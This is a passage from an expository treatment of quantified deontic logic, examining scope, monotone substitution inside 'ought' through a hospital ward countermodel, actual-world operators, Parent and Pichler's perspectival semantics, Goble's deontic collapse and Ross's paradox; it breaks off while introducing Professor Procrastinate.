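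This evidence doesn't force a single reading on "Every patient ought to be escorted", which contains no negation, but a pronoun can narrow the choice. Rabern and Todd note that their sentence seems equivalent to "Everyone should leave if they are infected". On the theory that the "if" clause restricts "should", "everyone" must take scope over "should" to bind "they", while "infected" stays inside the scope of "should". This has the same scope order as the intermediate formula ∀xO(Ax → Bx), except that the obligation depends on the best worlds in which the person is infected, whereas in SDL it depends on the best worlds overall.

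## Why replacing a predicate can fail inside an obligation

The wide and narrow readings also differ in which inferences they support. Consider this argument:

1. It ought to be that every patient is escorted.
2. Everyone in ward 3 is a patient.
3. So it ought to be that everyone in ward 3 is escorted.

It looks like the step from "Every nurse owns a bicycle" to "Every night nurse owns a bicycle", which replaces the restrictor with a more specific one. Without the words "it ought to be that", the argument would be valid. With them, the natural formulas are:

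- O∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x))
- ∀x(Ward3(x) → Patient(x))
- O∀x(Ward3(x) → Escorted(x))

The middle formula has no O, so it is an actual inclusion, meaning that it concerns only who is in ward 3 in the actual world. The argument is invalid because the inclusion may fail in other worlds.

### The ward 3 countermodel

Ward 3 is due for repainting, and only Ben, the painter, ought to be in it. But the hospital is short of beds, so it has put Ada, the only patient, in ward 3, and Ben has gone home. In the ideal world, Ada has a bed in ward 1, the robot escorts her, and Ben is painting ward 3.

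| Predicate | Actual world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| patient | Ada | Ada |
| in ward 3 | Ada | Ben |
| escorted | nobody | Ada |

The first premise is true because, in the ideal world, Ada is the only patient and the robot escorts her. The second is true because, in the actual world, Ada is the only person in ward 3 and she is a patient. The conclusion is false because, in the ideal world, Ben is painting in ward 3 and the robot does not escort him.

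The failure comes from "in ward 3", the predicate that the inference introduces. Missing people and conflicting duties don't cause it, since the same two people exist in both worlds and one ideal world satisfies every requirement. An unstable restrictor in the first premise isn't the cause either, because the patients are the same in both worlds, so the wide and narrow readings of that premise are equivalent here.

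On the narrow reading, the same step is valid:

- ∀x(Patient(x) → O Escorted(x))
- ∀x(Ward3(x) → Patient(x))
- ∀x(Ward3(x) → O Escorted(x))

Anyone who is actually in ward 3 is a patient, by the second premise, and therefore ought to be escorted, by the first. The proof treats "ought to be escorted" as a single predicate, like "owns a bicycle", and does not depend on who is in ward 3 in an ideal world. In the model, the narrow conclusion concerns only Ada, and it is true.

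So if the rule has narrow scope, a nurse can look round ward 3 and correctly conclude that each person there is owed an escort. But she would be wrong to then pin a notice to the door saying that whoever is in ward 3 ought to be escorted, because the notice would apply to the painter.

In the actual world of this model, "patient" and "in ward 3" are true of exactly the same person. The countermodel therefore shows that replacing a predicate inside an obligation can fail even when the new predicate has the same actual extension. Linguists call such contexts intensional. Gotham (2020), in *Intensional independence without world variables in LFG+Glue*, defines an extensional context as one where swapping expressions that refer to the same thing preserves truth value, and an intensional context as one where the swap may change it. In Gotham's example, Malcolm can know that Elizabeth is Queen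 of the UK without knowing that she is Queen of Australia.

The view that "ought" is extensional, which Parent and Pichler discuss, applies only to terms for individuals. In the actual world, "the person in ward 3" refers to Ada. If it still refers to her inside O, then "The person in ward 3 ought to be escorted" is true in the countermodel. "Everyone in ward 3" isn't a term for an individual, and in the ideal world its restrictor, "in ward 3", is true of Ben. So one can accept that "ought" is extensional for terms and still reject the ward 3 argument.

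### Which worlds the inclusion has to cover

The wide-scope argument becomes valid if its second premise is also an obligation, O∀x(Ward3(x) → Patient(x)). "Every patient is escorted" and "Everyone in ward 3 is a patient" together imply "Everyone in ward 3 is escorted", so if the first two hold in every ideal world, the third does too. In SDL the proof uses axiom K and inheritance. The original second premise has no O, and we can't add one in SDL because A doesn't imply OA.

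The strengthened premise is an ideal inclusion. Its formula begins with O, but it needn't be a rule that anyone has laid down. For example, "All surgeons are doctors" holds in every ideal world because of what surgeons are.

A result about first-order logic helps locate the fault more precisely. Van Benthem and Liu compare replacing a predicate P with a more general Q to enlarging P, so that more things count as Ps. For example, "mammal" was enlarged when people discovered that whales are not fish. "Some mammals live over a hundred years" cannot become false through such a change. Van Benthem and Liu prove that a first-order sentence that stays true under one of these steps also stays true under the other. If a sentence stays true whenever P is enlarged, it also stays true when Q replaces P, because P can be enlarged until it has the same extension as Q. The premise "all Ps are Qs" guarantees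 that this only adds members.

That guarantee is too weak once the language contains O. A predicate now has an extension in each world, and the replacement has to enlarge that extension, or reduce it for a downward position, in every world where the sentence uses the predicate. In the countermodel, replacing "patient" with "in ward 3" leaves the actual extension unchanged but changes the ideal one from Ada to Ben, which isn't a reduction. The restrictor of "every" is still downward monotone inside O, because shrinking the extension of "patient" in any ideal world can't make the obligation false. But the inclusion premise doesn't establish that the new predicate is more specific in the ideal worlds.

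The general rule for sentences with a single O is:

- Replacing a predicate outside O needs an actual inclusion.
- Replacing a predicate inside O needs an ideal inclusion.
- A necessary inclusion is enough in both cases.

The inclusion must also run in the direction that the position requires, downward or upward.

To prove the rule for "every" and "some", let A_w be the set of individuals who are A at w. Let S_B be the set of individuals who ought to be B, meaning those who are B in every world that is ideal relative to w.

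On the narrow reading, the restrictor A is outside O. "Every", ∀x(Ax → OBx), is then true at w when A_w is a subset of S_B. If all Cs are As at w, C_w is a subset of A_w and so of S_B, which means C can replace A. "Some", ∃x(Ax ∧ OBx), is true at w when A_w and S_B share a member. If all As are Cs at w, that member is also in C_w, so C can again replace A. Neither argument depends on who is an A in any other world.

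Suppose the restrictor A is inside the scope of O. O∀x(Ax → Bx) is true at w when every A is a B in every ideal world. If every C is an A in those worlds, then every C is also a B there, so O∀x(Cx → Bx) is true at w. O∃x(Ax ∧ Bx) is true at w when every ideal world contains an A that is a B. If every A is a C in those worlds, then each of them also contains a C that is a B, so O∃x(Cx ∧ Bx) is true at w.

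Suppose all Bs are Ds in every ideal world. Then D can replace B as the main predicate under both quantifiers, on either reading. On the wide reading, this is because any individual who is a B at an ideal world v is also a D at v. On the narrow reading, it is because anyone who is a B in every ideal world is also a D in every ideal world, so S_B is a subset of S_D.

A necessary inclusion holds in every possible world, including the actual world and all the ideal ones, so each part of the proof works.

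The rule also covers permission. "It is permissible that every patient goes home" is true when every patient goes home in at least one ideal world, and an ideal inclusion holds in that world because it holds in all of them. Negation reverses the direction of the replacement but doesn't change which worlds matter. If every patient is forbidden to smoke, ∀x(Ax → O¬Bx), then every patient is forbidden to smoke cigars. The negation puts "smoke" in a downward position, and the O means that replacing it requires an ideal inclusion.

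When obligations are nested, the inclusion needed to replace a predicate depends on how many O's the predicate is inside. Suppose it ought to be that every patient has a claim to an escort, O∀x(Patient(x) → O Escorted(x)). "Patient" is inside one O, so replacing it requires an ideal inclusion, but "Escorted" is inside two, so replacing it requires an inclusion that holds in the worlds that are ideal relative to the ideal worlds.

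### When only the ideal inclusion holds

An ideal inclusion doesn't allow us to replace a predicate outside O, even though it may look like the stronger premise. Suppose the painting is finished and ward 3 is now for patients only. Ada ought to be in bed there, but she is on a trolley in the corridor because Ben, her visitor, has fallen asleep in her bed.

| Predicate | Actual world | Ideal world |
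|---|---|---|
| patient | Ada | Ada |
| in ward 3 | Ben | Ada |
| escorted | nobody | Ada |

Ada is the only actual patient, and the robot escorts her in the ideal world, so every actual patient ought to be escorted. In the ideal world, everyone in ward 3 is a patient. But it doesn't follow that everyone actually in ward 3 ought to be escorted, because Ben is actually in ward 3 but isn't a patient, and he has no claim to an escort.

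The inference with "some" also fails in the same model. Ada is a patient who ought to be escorted, and in the ideal world every patient is in ward 3, but nobody who is actually in ward 3 ought to be escorted.

Both inferences would be safe if the actual world were one of its own ideal worlds, because any inclusion between predicates that held in every ideal world would then hold in the actual world too. SDL doesn't guarantee that the actual world is ideal, which is why OA doesn't imply A. For example, Ben can be asleep in ward 3 without being a patient, even though only patients ought to be there.

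### Narrow scope protects only the restrictor

The narrow reading made the ward 3 argument valid, so it is tempting to regard narrow scope as a general cure. But it does nothing for the main predicate. Suppose Ada is the only patient in either world. In the actual world nobody has charged the robot properly, so it escorts her very slowly and she arrives late. In the ideal world it has a full battery and gets her there on time. Now consider:

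1. Every patient ought to be escorted.
2. Everyone whom the robot escorts is late.
3. So every patient ought to be late.

On both readings, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument also fails with "some patient" in place of "every patient". Moving the quantifier outside O moves "patient" out too but leaves "escorted" inside, so replacing "escorted" still requires the inclusion between the two predicates to hold in ideal worlds.

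The mistake gets worse when an agent neglects a duty completely. If the robot has been idle all day, "Everyone whom the robot escorts is late" is true because there is no counterexample, and so is "Everyone whom the robot escorts is in Belgium". If an actual inclusion were enough to justify replacing the main predicate, it would follow that every patient ought to be late and ought to be in Belgium.

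The results for both quantifiers are as follows.

| Formula | Predicate to replace | Replacement | Is actual inclusion enough? | Is ideal inclusion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O∀x(Ax → Bx) | restrictor | more specific | no | yes |
| O∀x(Ax → Bx) | main predicate | more general | no | yes |
| ∀x(Ax → OBx) | restrictor | more specific | yes | no |
| ∀x(Ax → OBx) | main predicate | more general | no | yes |
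| O∃x(Ax ∧ Bx) | restrictor | more general | no | yes |
| O∃x(Ax ∧ Bx) | main predicate | more general | no | yes |
| ∃x(Ax ∧ OBx) | restrictor | more general | yes | no |
| ∃x(Ax ∧ OBx) | main predicate | more general | no | yes |

The proof above establishes every "yes", and three models establish every "no". The model with the late arrival refutes all four inferences that replace the main predicate. The model with the visitor asleep in ward 3 refutes the two that use an ideal inclusion to replace a restrictor outside O. The model with the painter refutes the two that use an actual inclusion to replace a restrictor inside O, including the one with "some". In this model, it ought to be that some patient is escorted, and every actual patient is in ward 3, but in the ideal world the robot escorts nobody from ward 3.

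If the inclusion were necessary, every row would have a "yes", but the conclusion could still sound wrong. *Monotonicity in Intensional Contexts* (Yan 2023) gives the example of Baoyu, who is allergic to all seafood except salmon and wants salmon for dinner. It is odd to conclude that he wants seafood. Salmon is seafood in every world, so the ward 3 diagnosis doesn't apply. Yan explains the oddity by what the conclusion suggests to a listener.

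### Restoring the inference without moving the quantifier

Giving O narrow scope moves the quantifier outside O and makes the restrictor apply to people in the actual world. The actual-world restrictor @A makes only the second change, because it stays inside O and still picks out the actual As.

With @, the ward 3 argument is valid even though the quantifier stays inside O. The premise is now O∀x(@Patient(x) → Escorted(x)). If @Ward3 is true of someone at an ideal world v, that person is in ward 3 in the actual world and is therefore an actual patient, so @Patient is also true of them at v. By the premise, the robot escorts them at v. Since v can be any ideal world, O∀x(@Ward3(x) → Escorted(x)) follows. In the painter's model, this obligation concerns Ada and not Ben.

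One could object that with a constant domain this formula is equivalent to the narrow-scope obligation, so the quantifier has in effect moved after all. "Some" provides a better test, because there the two readings differ. Recall the hospital that needs one bed back from Ada or Ben, where "One of the patients ought to be at home" is true only with the actual-world restrictor. Now add that every actual patient is in ward 3. It follows that one of the people actually in ward 3 ought to be at home:

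- O∃x(@Patient(x) ∧ Home(x))
- ∀x(Patient(x) → Ward3(x))
- O∃x(@Ward3(x) ∧ Home(x))

The inference is valid, the premises are true, and the quantifier has to remain inside O. Without @, the conclusion would require someone to be in ward 3 and at home at the same time. So the world at which the predicate is evaluated determines which inclusion we need, and scope matters only because it usually fixes that world.

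Linguists reached a similar conclusion from ordinary sentences. Von Fintel and Heim discuss Janet Dean Fodor's example "Mary wanted to buy a hat just like mine." The sentence can be true if Mary wants a Red Sox cap, no matter which, and doesn't know that the speaker owns one. "A" has to be inside the scope of "wanted", because Mary has no particular cap in mind, but "hat just like mine" describes caps as they are in the actual world. Von Fintel and Heim conclude that *de re* and *de dicto*, in Fodor's sense, are "not per se a distinction of scope". The distinction is still connected to scope, because a restrictor can be about the worlds that "wanted" introduces only if its quantifier is inside the scope of "wanted".

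It is unsettled whether English grammar does this with unspoken world variables, with hidden operators like @, or by moving the restrictor on its own, and von Fintel and Heim call the evidence mixed. The choice of mechanism doesn't affect the validity of the ward 3 argument, provided the truth conditions are the same.

The operator does add to what a modal language can express. Hodes, in *Axioms for Actuality*, gives the example "There could be something which actually doesn't exist". Quantified modal logic cannot express this sentence without some addition, and an operator for "actually" makes it easy to express. The hospital case can be handled without the operator by introducing a group first. One says that there is a group consisting of exactly the actual patients, and then, inside O, that some member of it is at home. A clerk who prints today's patient list before anyone plans the discharges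 does much the same thing.

Not every restrictor should carry @. If the hospital has just lost its last porter, it may still be true that there ought to be a porter on duty tonight, and this can't be about any actual porter. Von Fintel and Heim make a parallel point with "A neat-freak must have been here", said by someone who finds her desk tidied. She means that in every possibility she considers open, whoever came was neat in that possibility. An actual-world restrictor would allow a possibility in which the only visitor was Bill and he was a slob, as long as Bill is actually neat.

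Adding @ to the main predicate doesn't help either. With @ on both predicates, O∀x(@Patient(x) → @Escorted(x)) no longer expresses an obligation. Each predicate keeps its actual extension in every world, so the formula is true exactly when every actual patient is actually escorted. A hospital that escorted none of its patients would then have no duty to escort them. Von Fintel and Heim notice the same problem with "John wants to leave". If "leave" were evaluated in the actual world, the content of John's desire would be true in either every possible world or none.

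English seems to exclude such readings. Von Fintel and Heim report Percus's example "Mary thinks that my brother is Canadian", spoken by an American. Suppose Mary mistakes Pierre, a Canadian, for the speaker's brother and infers that Pierre is American too. Speakers judge the sentence false, though it would be true if "Canadian" could describe Pierre as he actually is while "my brother" described him as Mary sees him. Percus generalises that the main predicate must be interpreted relative to the nearest operator above it, which in an ought-sentence is O. If this holds for "ought" as well, no reading of "Every patient ought to be escorted" lets us replace "escorted" with another predicate merely because everyone actually escorted satisfies that predicate.

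### The prime ministers of India

The same failure occurs with time in place of obligation. Van Benthem and Liu give this example:

1. Prime ministers of India are male.
2. Indira Gandhi became prime minister of India.
3. So Indira Gandhi became male.

The generalisation was true only until her election. To interpret "became", we have to evaluate the predicate at a moment when the inclusion no longer holds, much as O has us evaluate it at a world where the inclusion doesn't hold.

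Gandhi's election made the generalisation false, so nobody could keep asserting it once she was in office. But "Everyone in ward 3 is a patient" remains true in the actual world, so a nurse can check it repeatedly without learning that it is false in the ideal world.

Van Benthem and Liu remark that inference in such contexts generally needs inclusion premises that are "modalized to the right degree". A "strong inclusion", true in all worlds, would always be enough, but a weaker one may be enough if it matches the conclusion. For example, if a law passed shortly before the election had given prime ministers emergency powers, it would follow that Gandhi acquired them, even though earlier prime ministers had lacked them.

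The right degree of inclusion for replacing a predicate inside an obligation with one O is ideal inclusion, which holds in every ideal world. Suppose the hospital decides that only patients are to be in ward 3. Then in every ideal world, everyone in ward 3 is a patient. This inclusion isn't necessary, because a visitor could wander in, and it may not even be actual, because one may already have done so. Together with "It ought to be that every patient is escorted", the ideal inclusion still implies "It ought to be that everyone in ward 3 is escorted".

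Van Benthem and Liu also explain why textbooks rarely mention this. Textbooks often state upward monotonicity as a step from P to "P or Q". Logic guarantees that every P is a P or a Q in all possible worlds, so the difference between a local inclusion and a universal one never shows up. The step from "in ward 3" to "patient" relies on a local inclusion, and most of the inclusions that people rely on in practice are local too.

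### Circumstances that speakers hold fixed

People do make the ward 3 inference, and they often seem entitled to it. The linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of "ought" suggests why. In *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, Cariani presents a simplified version in which context supplies a modal base f, which picks out the set f(w) of worlds relevant from w, and an ordering, which ranks them. The ideal worlds are the best ones in f(w).

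Anything true throughout f(w) is therefore true in every ideal world. Cariani's example is "You may fix your sidewalk", which we would plausibly understand relative to worlds where the city's laws and the relevant circumstances are about the same as here. In a conversation about this afternoon's escorts, the relevant circumstances may include who is a patient and who is in which ward. If they do, Ada is a patient and the only person in ward 3 in every world in f(w). The world where Ben is painting is excluded, so the inclusion that holds in the actual world holds in every ideal world too, and the wide-scope argument is sound.

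But for the same reason, everything the speakers hold fixed counts as obligatory. "It ought to be that Ada is in ward 3" is now true, although the hospital put her there only because it was short of beds. To say that she ought to be in ward 1, the speakers have to let her location vary again, which makes the painter's world relevant again. No single choice of relevant worlds makes it true both that Ada ought to be in ward 1 and that the people in ward 3 ought to be just those who are there now.

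## Semantic accounts of the failure: normative systems and actual-world evaluation

The painter's model refutes the ward 3 argument, but it stipulates which world is ideal. Adding a system of norms to the model would explain more, by showing which inclusions come from the hospital's rules and which are accidents of today's bed allocation. Defenders of another approach, which starts with names and descriptions, hold that a term inside "ought" keeps its actual reference, which permits replacements that fail inside "necessarily". If they are right, one might try to rescue the argument by treating predicates the same way.

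### Norms and facts

Allan Gibbard developed the idea of a normative system in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), which argues that to call an act or a feeling rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. To study the logic of such judgements, he pairs a possible world w, which settles every matter of fact, with a complete system of norms N, which classifies the acts open to someone in any circumstances as forbidden, optional or required. "Leaving Ada alone is forbidden" holds at the pair ⟨w, N⟩ when N forbids leaving Ada alone in the circumstances of w. Someone who rejects N can still work out what N forbids. Real rulebooks leave some cases undecided, so we can represent one by the set of all complete systems that agree with it on the cases it decides.

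A first-order deontic event model applies this idea to quantified obligations. The model includes a normative system and uses it to interpret the deontic words. This leads to a general result that explains why monotone inferences can fail in sentences with both a quantifier and a deontic word.

Two hospitals that differ only in their rules show why it helps to keep norms and facts separate. In both, Ada is the only patient and the only person in ward 3, and the rules require the robot to escort every patient. The first hospital reserves ward 3 for patients, while the second sets it aside for the painter. "It ought to be that everyone in ward 3 is escorted" follows only in the first hospital, because only its rules guarantee that everyone in ward 3 is a patient whenever people follow them.

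Particular events are easier to judge than general rules. Suppose that, in the hospital with the painter, the robot leaves Ada to walk out of ward 3 alone. "Leaving a patient to walk alone" and "leaving the person in ward 3 to walk alone" describe the same event, so if N forbids it under one description, N forbids it under the other. But the two phrases differ as general prohibitions, because only the second would protect the painter.

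Van Benthem and Liu raise the related question of whether Oedipus killed his father when he killed a man on the road without realising that the man was his father. They suggest that the answer depends on the description, and ask whether monotone inference should sometimes work with descriptions instead of with what they denote. We seem to need both for norms. A norm against killing one's father applies to the event on the road whatever Oedipus believed, though whether he is to blame is a separate question. But the norm has to be stated with a description, and "Do not kill your father" is a different norm from "Do not kill that man", even if both forbid the same killing.

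### Individual concepts

Descriptions also cause trouble when they pick out different people in different worlds. In the painter's model, "the person in ward 3" picks out Ada in the actual world and Ben in the ideal one. The description therefore corresponds to a function from worlds to individuals, which logicians call an individual concept. A person's name can be treated as a constant function that returns the same individual in every world.

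"The person in ward 3 ought to be painting" is true if we evaluate the concept in the ideal world, where it picks out Ben. It is false if we use the concept only to identify Ada and then ask what she ought to be doing. Both uses are common in English. A manager drawing up a rota might mean the first, whereas a nurse pointing through the door would mean the second.

Maria Aloni has studied quantifiers that range over individual concepts. If they range over all such concepts, "someone in particular" becomes too easy to satisfy. In the earlier example, a lifeguard can save only one of two swimmers, Ada or Ben, and may choose either. "Whoever the lifeguard rescues" is an individual concept, and it picks out a rescued person in every ideal world. So there would be "someone" who ought to be rescued, even though neither swimmer has the better claim. The converse Buridan formula, which moves from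 "Someone ought to be rescued" to a duty about someone in particular, would then be valid for the wrong reason.

Aloni's remedy lets quantifiers range over a conceptual cover, a set of concepts where exactly one concept picks out each individual in each world. The names "Ada" and "Ben" form a cover, and under it the claim that there is a particular swimmer who ought to be rescued is false. But "the one he rescues" and "the one he leaves" also form a cover if the lifeguard rescues exactly one of the two in every world of the model, and under that cover the claim is true again. Context has to supply the cover, and most people who ask whom the lifeguard ought to rescue want a name.

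Covers don't help the ward 3 argument. When O is outside the quantifier, we evaluate "everyone" at the ideal world, where the concepts in a cover pick out each person exactly once. So "everyone in ward 3 is escorted" is still false at that world whichever cover we use, because of Ben.

### Exchanging terms inside "ought"

Philosophers who take "ought" to be extensional reject the manager's use of "the person in ward 3", or at least set it aside. On their view, the only job of a description inside an obligation is to identify someone in the actual world, and any other term for the same person would do as well. In symbols, where φ′ results from φ by replacing some occurrences of the term t with s:

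t = s → (Oφ ↔ Oφ′)

In Parent and Pichler's example, it ought to be that the Pope blesses the pregnant woman. By the principle, if Jose is the Pope, it ought to be that Jose blesses her, and if Marie is the pregnant woman, it ought to be that the Pope blesses Marie. The principle therefore covers both the person who has the duty and the person who benefits from it. Castañeda accepted it because "a man's obligations are his regardless of his characterizations".

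The case for the principle depends on a carefully chosen example. Pichler and Parent's earlier paper, *Perspectival obligation and extensionality in an alethic-deontic setting*, used the premise that the Pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity. A referee objected that if Jose is the Pope but ought not to be, it is doubtful that *he* ought to live such a life. Pichler and Parent considered allowing t and s to be exchanged only when it is permissible that t = s. In the later version they keep the principle and replace the example, because the premise about sanctity is really a generic claim about popes.

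That diagnosis seems right. Jose is a pope in the actual world but not in the ideal ones, so whether "Every pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity" applies to him depends on its scope, as with the rule about thieves.

Parent and Pichler credit a further objection to Paul McNamara. In it, Jose became Pope by rigging an election whose rightful winner was Joey. So Jose is the Pope, and it ought to be that Joey is the Pope. Substituting "Jose" for "the Pope" yields the absurd conclusion that it ought to be that Joey is Jose. Parent and Pichler reply that "the Pope" identifies a man in the first premise but describes an office in the second, so the argument equivocates.

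The reply works, but it has a counterintuitive consequence. "Jose is Jose" is a truth of logic, so in SDL it is obligatory. Since Jose is the Pope, the principle then gives "It ought to be that Jose is the Pope", even though he stole the election. On the identifying use of "the Pope", this means only that a certain man ought to be himself, which is harmless. Saying who *should* hold the office requires a predicate, as in "Joey ought to be a pope". The consequence also undermines the proposed restriction to permissible identities, because if every true identity is obligatory, then by axiom D it is also permissible, and the restriction excludes none of them.

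### How every truth becomes obligatory

Goble found a more serious problem, the deontic collapse. Combined with ordinary assumptions, the principle implies φ ↔ Oφ for every sentence φ, so whatever is the case ought to be the case, and nothing else ought to be. The logic then can't represent violations, such as a late library book or an idle robot.

Goble's argument shows that if anything is obligatory, then every truth is obligatory. Parent and Pichler give a variant that uses □ ("necessarily") and the assumption that whatever is necessary is obligatory. Take "The floor is wet" as the truth, and suppose that Ada exists in every possible world.

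1. The floor is wet.
2. Necessarily, Ada exists.
3. Ada is the individual who is Ada and is such that the floor is wet.
4. It ought to be that Ada exists.
5. It ought to be that the individual who is Ada and is such that the floor is wet exists.
6. It ought to be that the floor is wet.

Step 3 follows from step 1, because adding a true clause to a description of Ada doesn't stop it from describing her. Step 4 follows from step 2. Step 5 replaces the name "Ada" with the description in step 3. Step 6 follows by inheritance, because if someone exists who is Ada and is such that the floor is wet, then the floor is wet.

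So every truth is obligatory. For the converse, suppose OA. By axiom D, O¬A is false. But by the argument just given, O¬A would be true if ¬A were true, so A is true.

We could instead reject the assumption that whatever is necessary (□) is obligatory (O), which is open to doubt, but that wouldn't affect Goble's original argument, which doesn't involve necessity. Parent and Pichler also show that making "ought" opaque to substitution wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem. If terms are interchangeable inside □, we can put the long description into step 2, move from "necessarily" to "ought", and reach the same conclusion without exchanging anything inside O.

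They have an independent reason for not wanting □ to allow such exchanges. There are eight planets, and necessarily eight is eight. It doesn't follow that necessarily the number of planets is eight, at least if "necessarily" means "always was, is and will be". (Before 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto, the usual count was nine.)

### A perspective for every obligation

Parent and Pichler respond to the collapse by restricting inheritance, as Goble did for SDL. They work in system F, one of Lennart Åqvist's logics of conditional obligation. F ranks worlds from better to worse, and "It ought to be that B, given A" is true when B holds in all of the best A-worlds. An unconditional obligation concerns the best worlds overall, which play the role of SDL's ideal worlds. They list four requirements for a first-order version of F:

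- Terms for the same thing are interchangeable inside "ought".
- They are not always interchangeable inside "necessarily".
- The logic doesn't collapse.
- It makes sense to say that someone ought to lack the very property used to identify them.

The last requirement concerns sentences such as "The Pope ought not to be Pope", said of Jose. The sentence is perfectly sensible if he stole the election. Suppose the worlds are as follows, with v the only best world:

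| Predicate | Actual world w | Best world v |
|---|---|---|
| pope | Jose | Joey |

If we evaluate the whole sentence "The Pope is not a pope" at v, "the Pope" refers to Joey, who is a pope there. The sentence is false at v, as it would be at any world with exactly one pope, so the obligation would be false too.

Parent and Pichler instead evaluate a sentence at one world from the perspective of another. Terms take their reference from the world of the perspective, while predicates take their extension from the world of evaluation. From the perspective of w, "the Pope" refers to Jose, who is not a pope at v. So "The Pope is not a pope" is true at v from the perspective of w, and at w it ought to be that the Pope is not a pope.

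The same device blocks the collapse. Suppose the floor is wet in the actual world and dry in the best world, and Ada exists in both. From the actual perspective, the long description in step 5 refers to Ada. Step 5 is true because she exists in the best world, but step 6 is false because the floor is dry there. The clause about the floor helps identify Ada by describing the actual world, not the best one.

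Inheritance must therefore fail for some logical truths. "If the individual who is Ada and is such that the floor is wet exists, then the floor is wet" is true at every world when we evaluate it from that world's own perspective. It can be false when the perspective and the world of evaluation differ, and O makes them differ. Under the restricted rule, we first replace each name and description with a variable, and inheritance applies only if the resulting implication is still valid. Here the result is "If x exists, the floor is wet", which isn't valid. "If Ada is escorted and awake, she is escorted" becomes "If x is escorted and awake, x is escorted", which is valid, so the rule still allows everyday uses of inheritance.

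Parent and Pichler use two necessity operators. One covers every world from the present perspective and allows terms to be exchanged, as O does. The other covers every world from every perspective, and so distinguishes "eight" from "the number of planets". The resulting system's axioms are sound, but Parent and Pichler leave open whether they are complete. The system also keeps the principle that whatever is necessary is obligatory. They concede that this may be counter-intuitive and mention another definition of necessity that would avoid it.

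One practical benefit is that general duties apply to people however they are described. If everyone ought to live in an eco-friendly way, ∀xO Eco(x), and the person in ward 3 exists, then the person in ward 3 ought to live in an eco-friendly way. Modal logics often restrict this step when a term can refer to different things in different worlds. The step still fails for O∀x Eco(x), because Parent and Pichler don't assume a constant domain.

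Scope alone gives much the same results. In 1948 Arthur Smullyan answered Quine's puzzles about necessity by pointing out that a description can take scope inside or outside "necessarily". Step 5 has two readings of the same kind. With the description outside O, the step means that exactly one individual is Ada and is such that the floor is wet, and that it ought to be that this individual exists. This follows from the earlier steps but implies nothing about what the floor ought to be like. With the description inside O, the step implies that the floor ought to be wet but no longer follows from the earlier steps, so neither reading alone produces the collapse.

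This treatment preserves inheritance, which is a considerable advantage. Parent and Pichler themselves prove that, when there is exactly one pope, "The Pope ought not to be Pope" is equivalent in their logic to ∃x(Pope(x) ∧ O¬Pope(x)), with the quantifier outside O. However, the scope treatment needs an explanation of why descriptions so regularly take scope outside "ought" when they often stay inside "necessarily". Parent and Pichler build that difference into the operators. Their logic is more attractive the more firmly one believes that "ought" requires the identifying use, but the rota manager case is some evidence that it doesn't.

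### Do predicates work like terms?

The ward 3 argument is still invalid under the perspectival semantics. "Everyone in ward 3 is escorted" contains no names or descriptions for the actual perspective to fix, and both predicates have their ideal-world extensions, as in SDL.

Predicates *within* descriptions do behave differently. In "The patient in ward 3 ought to be escorted", we use "patient" and "in ward 3" to identify Ada in the actual world, and evaluate only "escorted" at the ideal world. The description's predicates work much as they would with the actual-world restrictor @. Parent and Pichler note that this resembles logics with a word for "actually", and cite a sentence discussed by Hughes and Cresswell, "It might have been that everyone actually happy was sad", but they leave a proper comparison for another occasion.

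If every predicate kept its actual extension inside O, predicates true of the same actual individuals would be interchangeable inside an obligation. In the painter's model, "patient" and "in ward 3" are both true of Ada alone, so the ward 3 argument would be valid.

But the collapse would return, and in fewer steps. "Every patient is a patient" is a truth of logic, so it is obligatory in SDL. If the hospital floor is wet in the actual world, "patient" and "patient in a hospital with a wet floor" are true of the same people there. Replacing the second "patient" with the longer phrase then gives "It ought to be that every patient is a patient in a hospital with a wet floor". If every ideal world contains a patient, it follows that the hospital floor ought to be wet.

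We can remove the assumption about patients by starting with "Everything is identical to itself", ∀x(x = x). If φ is any truth, then everything that satisfies x = x also satisfies x = x ∧ φ. Replacing the first predicate with the second inside O∀x(x = x) gives O∀x(x = x ∧ φ). Every world contains at least one individual, so inheritance gives Oφ.

Goble's restriction on inheritance doesn't block this argument, because it replaces names and descriptions with variables, and the argument needn't contain either. A stronger restriction would have to block the step from "Everything is self-identical and the floor is wet" to "The floor is wet", and a logic of obligation without that step would be hard to use.

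The derivation needs only an actual inclusion in one direction, namely that everything self-identical is *actually* self-identical and such that φ. Yan states monotone replacement for first-order logic as a rule with the premise ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)). The rule is sound for that language, but adding O and keeping the rule unchanged would make every truth obligatory. The ward 3 argument is a mild instance of this pattern, which would erase the distinction between what is and what ought to be. Even someone who distrusts ideal worlds therefore has reason to reject the pattern.

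A more modest proposal puts @ only on restrictors, so that only they take their actual extensions. This avoids the collapse, because the main predicate's extension still varies from world to world, and it makes the ward 3 argument valid. But it would prevent us from combining some duties that should be combined. Suppose the hospital has wrongly turned Ben away. He ought to be a patient, and it ought to be that every patient is escorted. On the wide-scope reading, it follows that Ben ought to be escorted, since he is a patient in every ideal world and every patient there has an escort. If "patient" meant "actual patient", the rule about escorts would not apply to him, because the hospital never admitted him.

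## From a specific duty to a more general one: Ross, Professor Procrastinate and the right button

The ward 3 argument fails because its premise, that everyone in ward 3 is a patient, is guaranteed only for the actual world. Other arguments sound just as bad even though the inclusion they rely on holds necessarily. In every possible world, whoever posts a letter posts it or burns it. So, by inheritance, someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

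These arguments are valid in SDL. The painter's model makes the ward 3 premises true and the conclusion false, but no model does this for the letter. If you post the letter in every ideal world, then you post it or burn it in every ideal world. Anyone who accepts the premise can therefore deny the conclusion only by rejecting SDL's clause for O. Those who keep the clause have to explain why the conclusion sounds false even though it is true.

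### Three arguments with a necessary inclusion

Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, published the letter example in 1941 as a puzzle about commands. With "ought", it becomes:

1. You ought to post the letter.
2. Necessarily, if you post the letter, you post it or burn it.
3. So you ought to post the letter or burn it.

The same trouble arises with "some" as with "or". In *The best we can (expect to) get?*, the linguist Kai von Fintel (2012) imagines that you ought to invite Professor Edgington, an expert on conditionals. It is odd to conclude that you ought to invite some expert on conditionals, and odder still that you ought to invite "some expert or other".

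Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced Professor Procrastinate in 1986. An editor has invited him to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. He has the time, but if he accepts he will keep putting the work off, and the review will come very late or not at all. If he declines, someone less qualified but more reliable will write it.

1. Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review.
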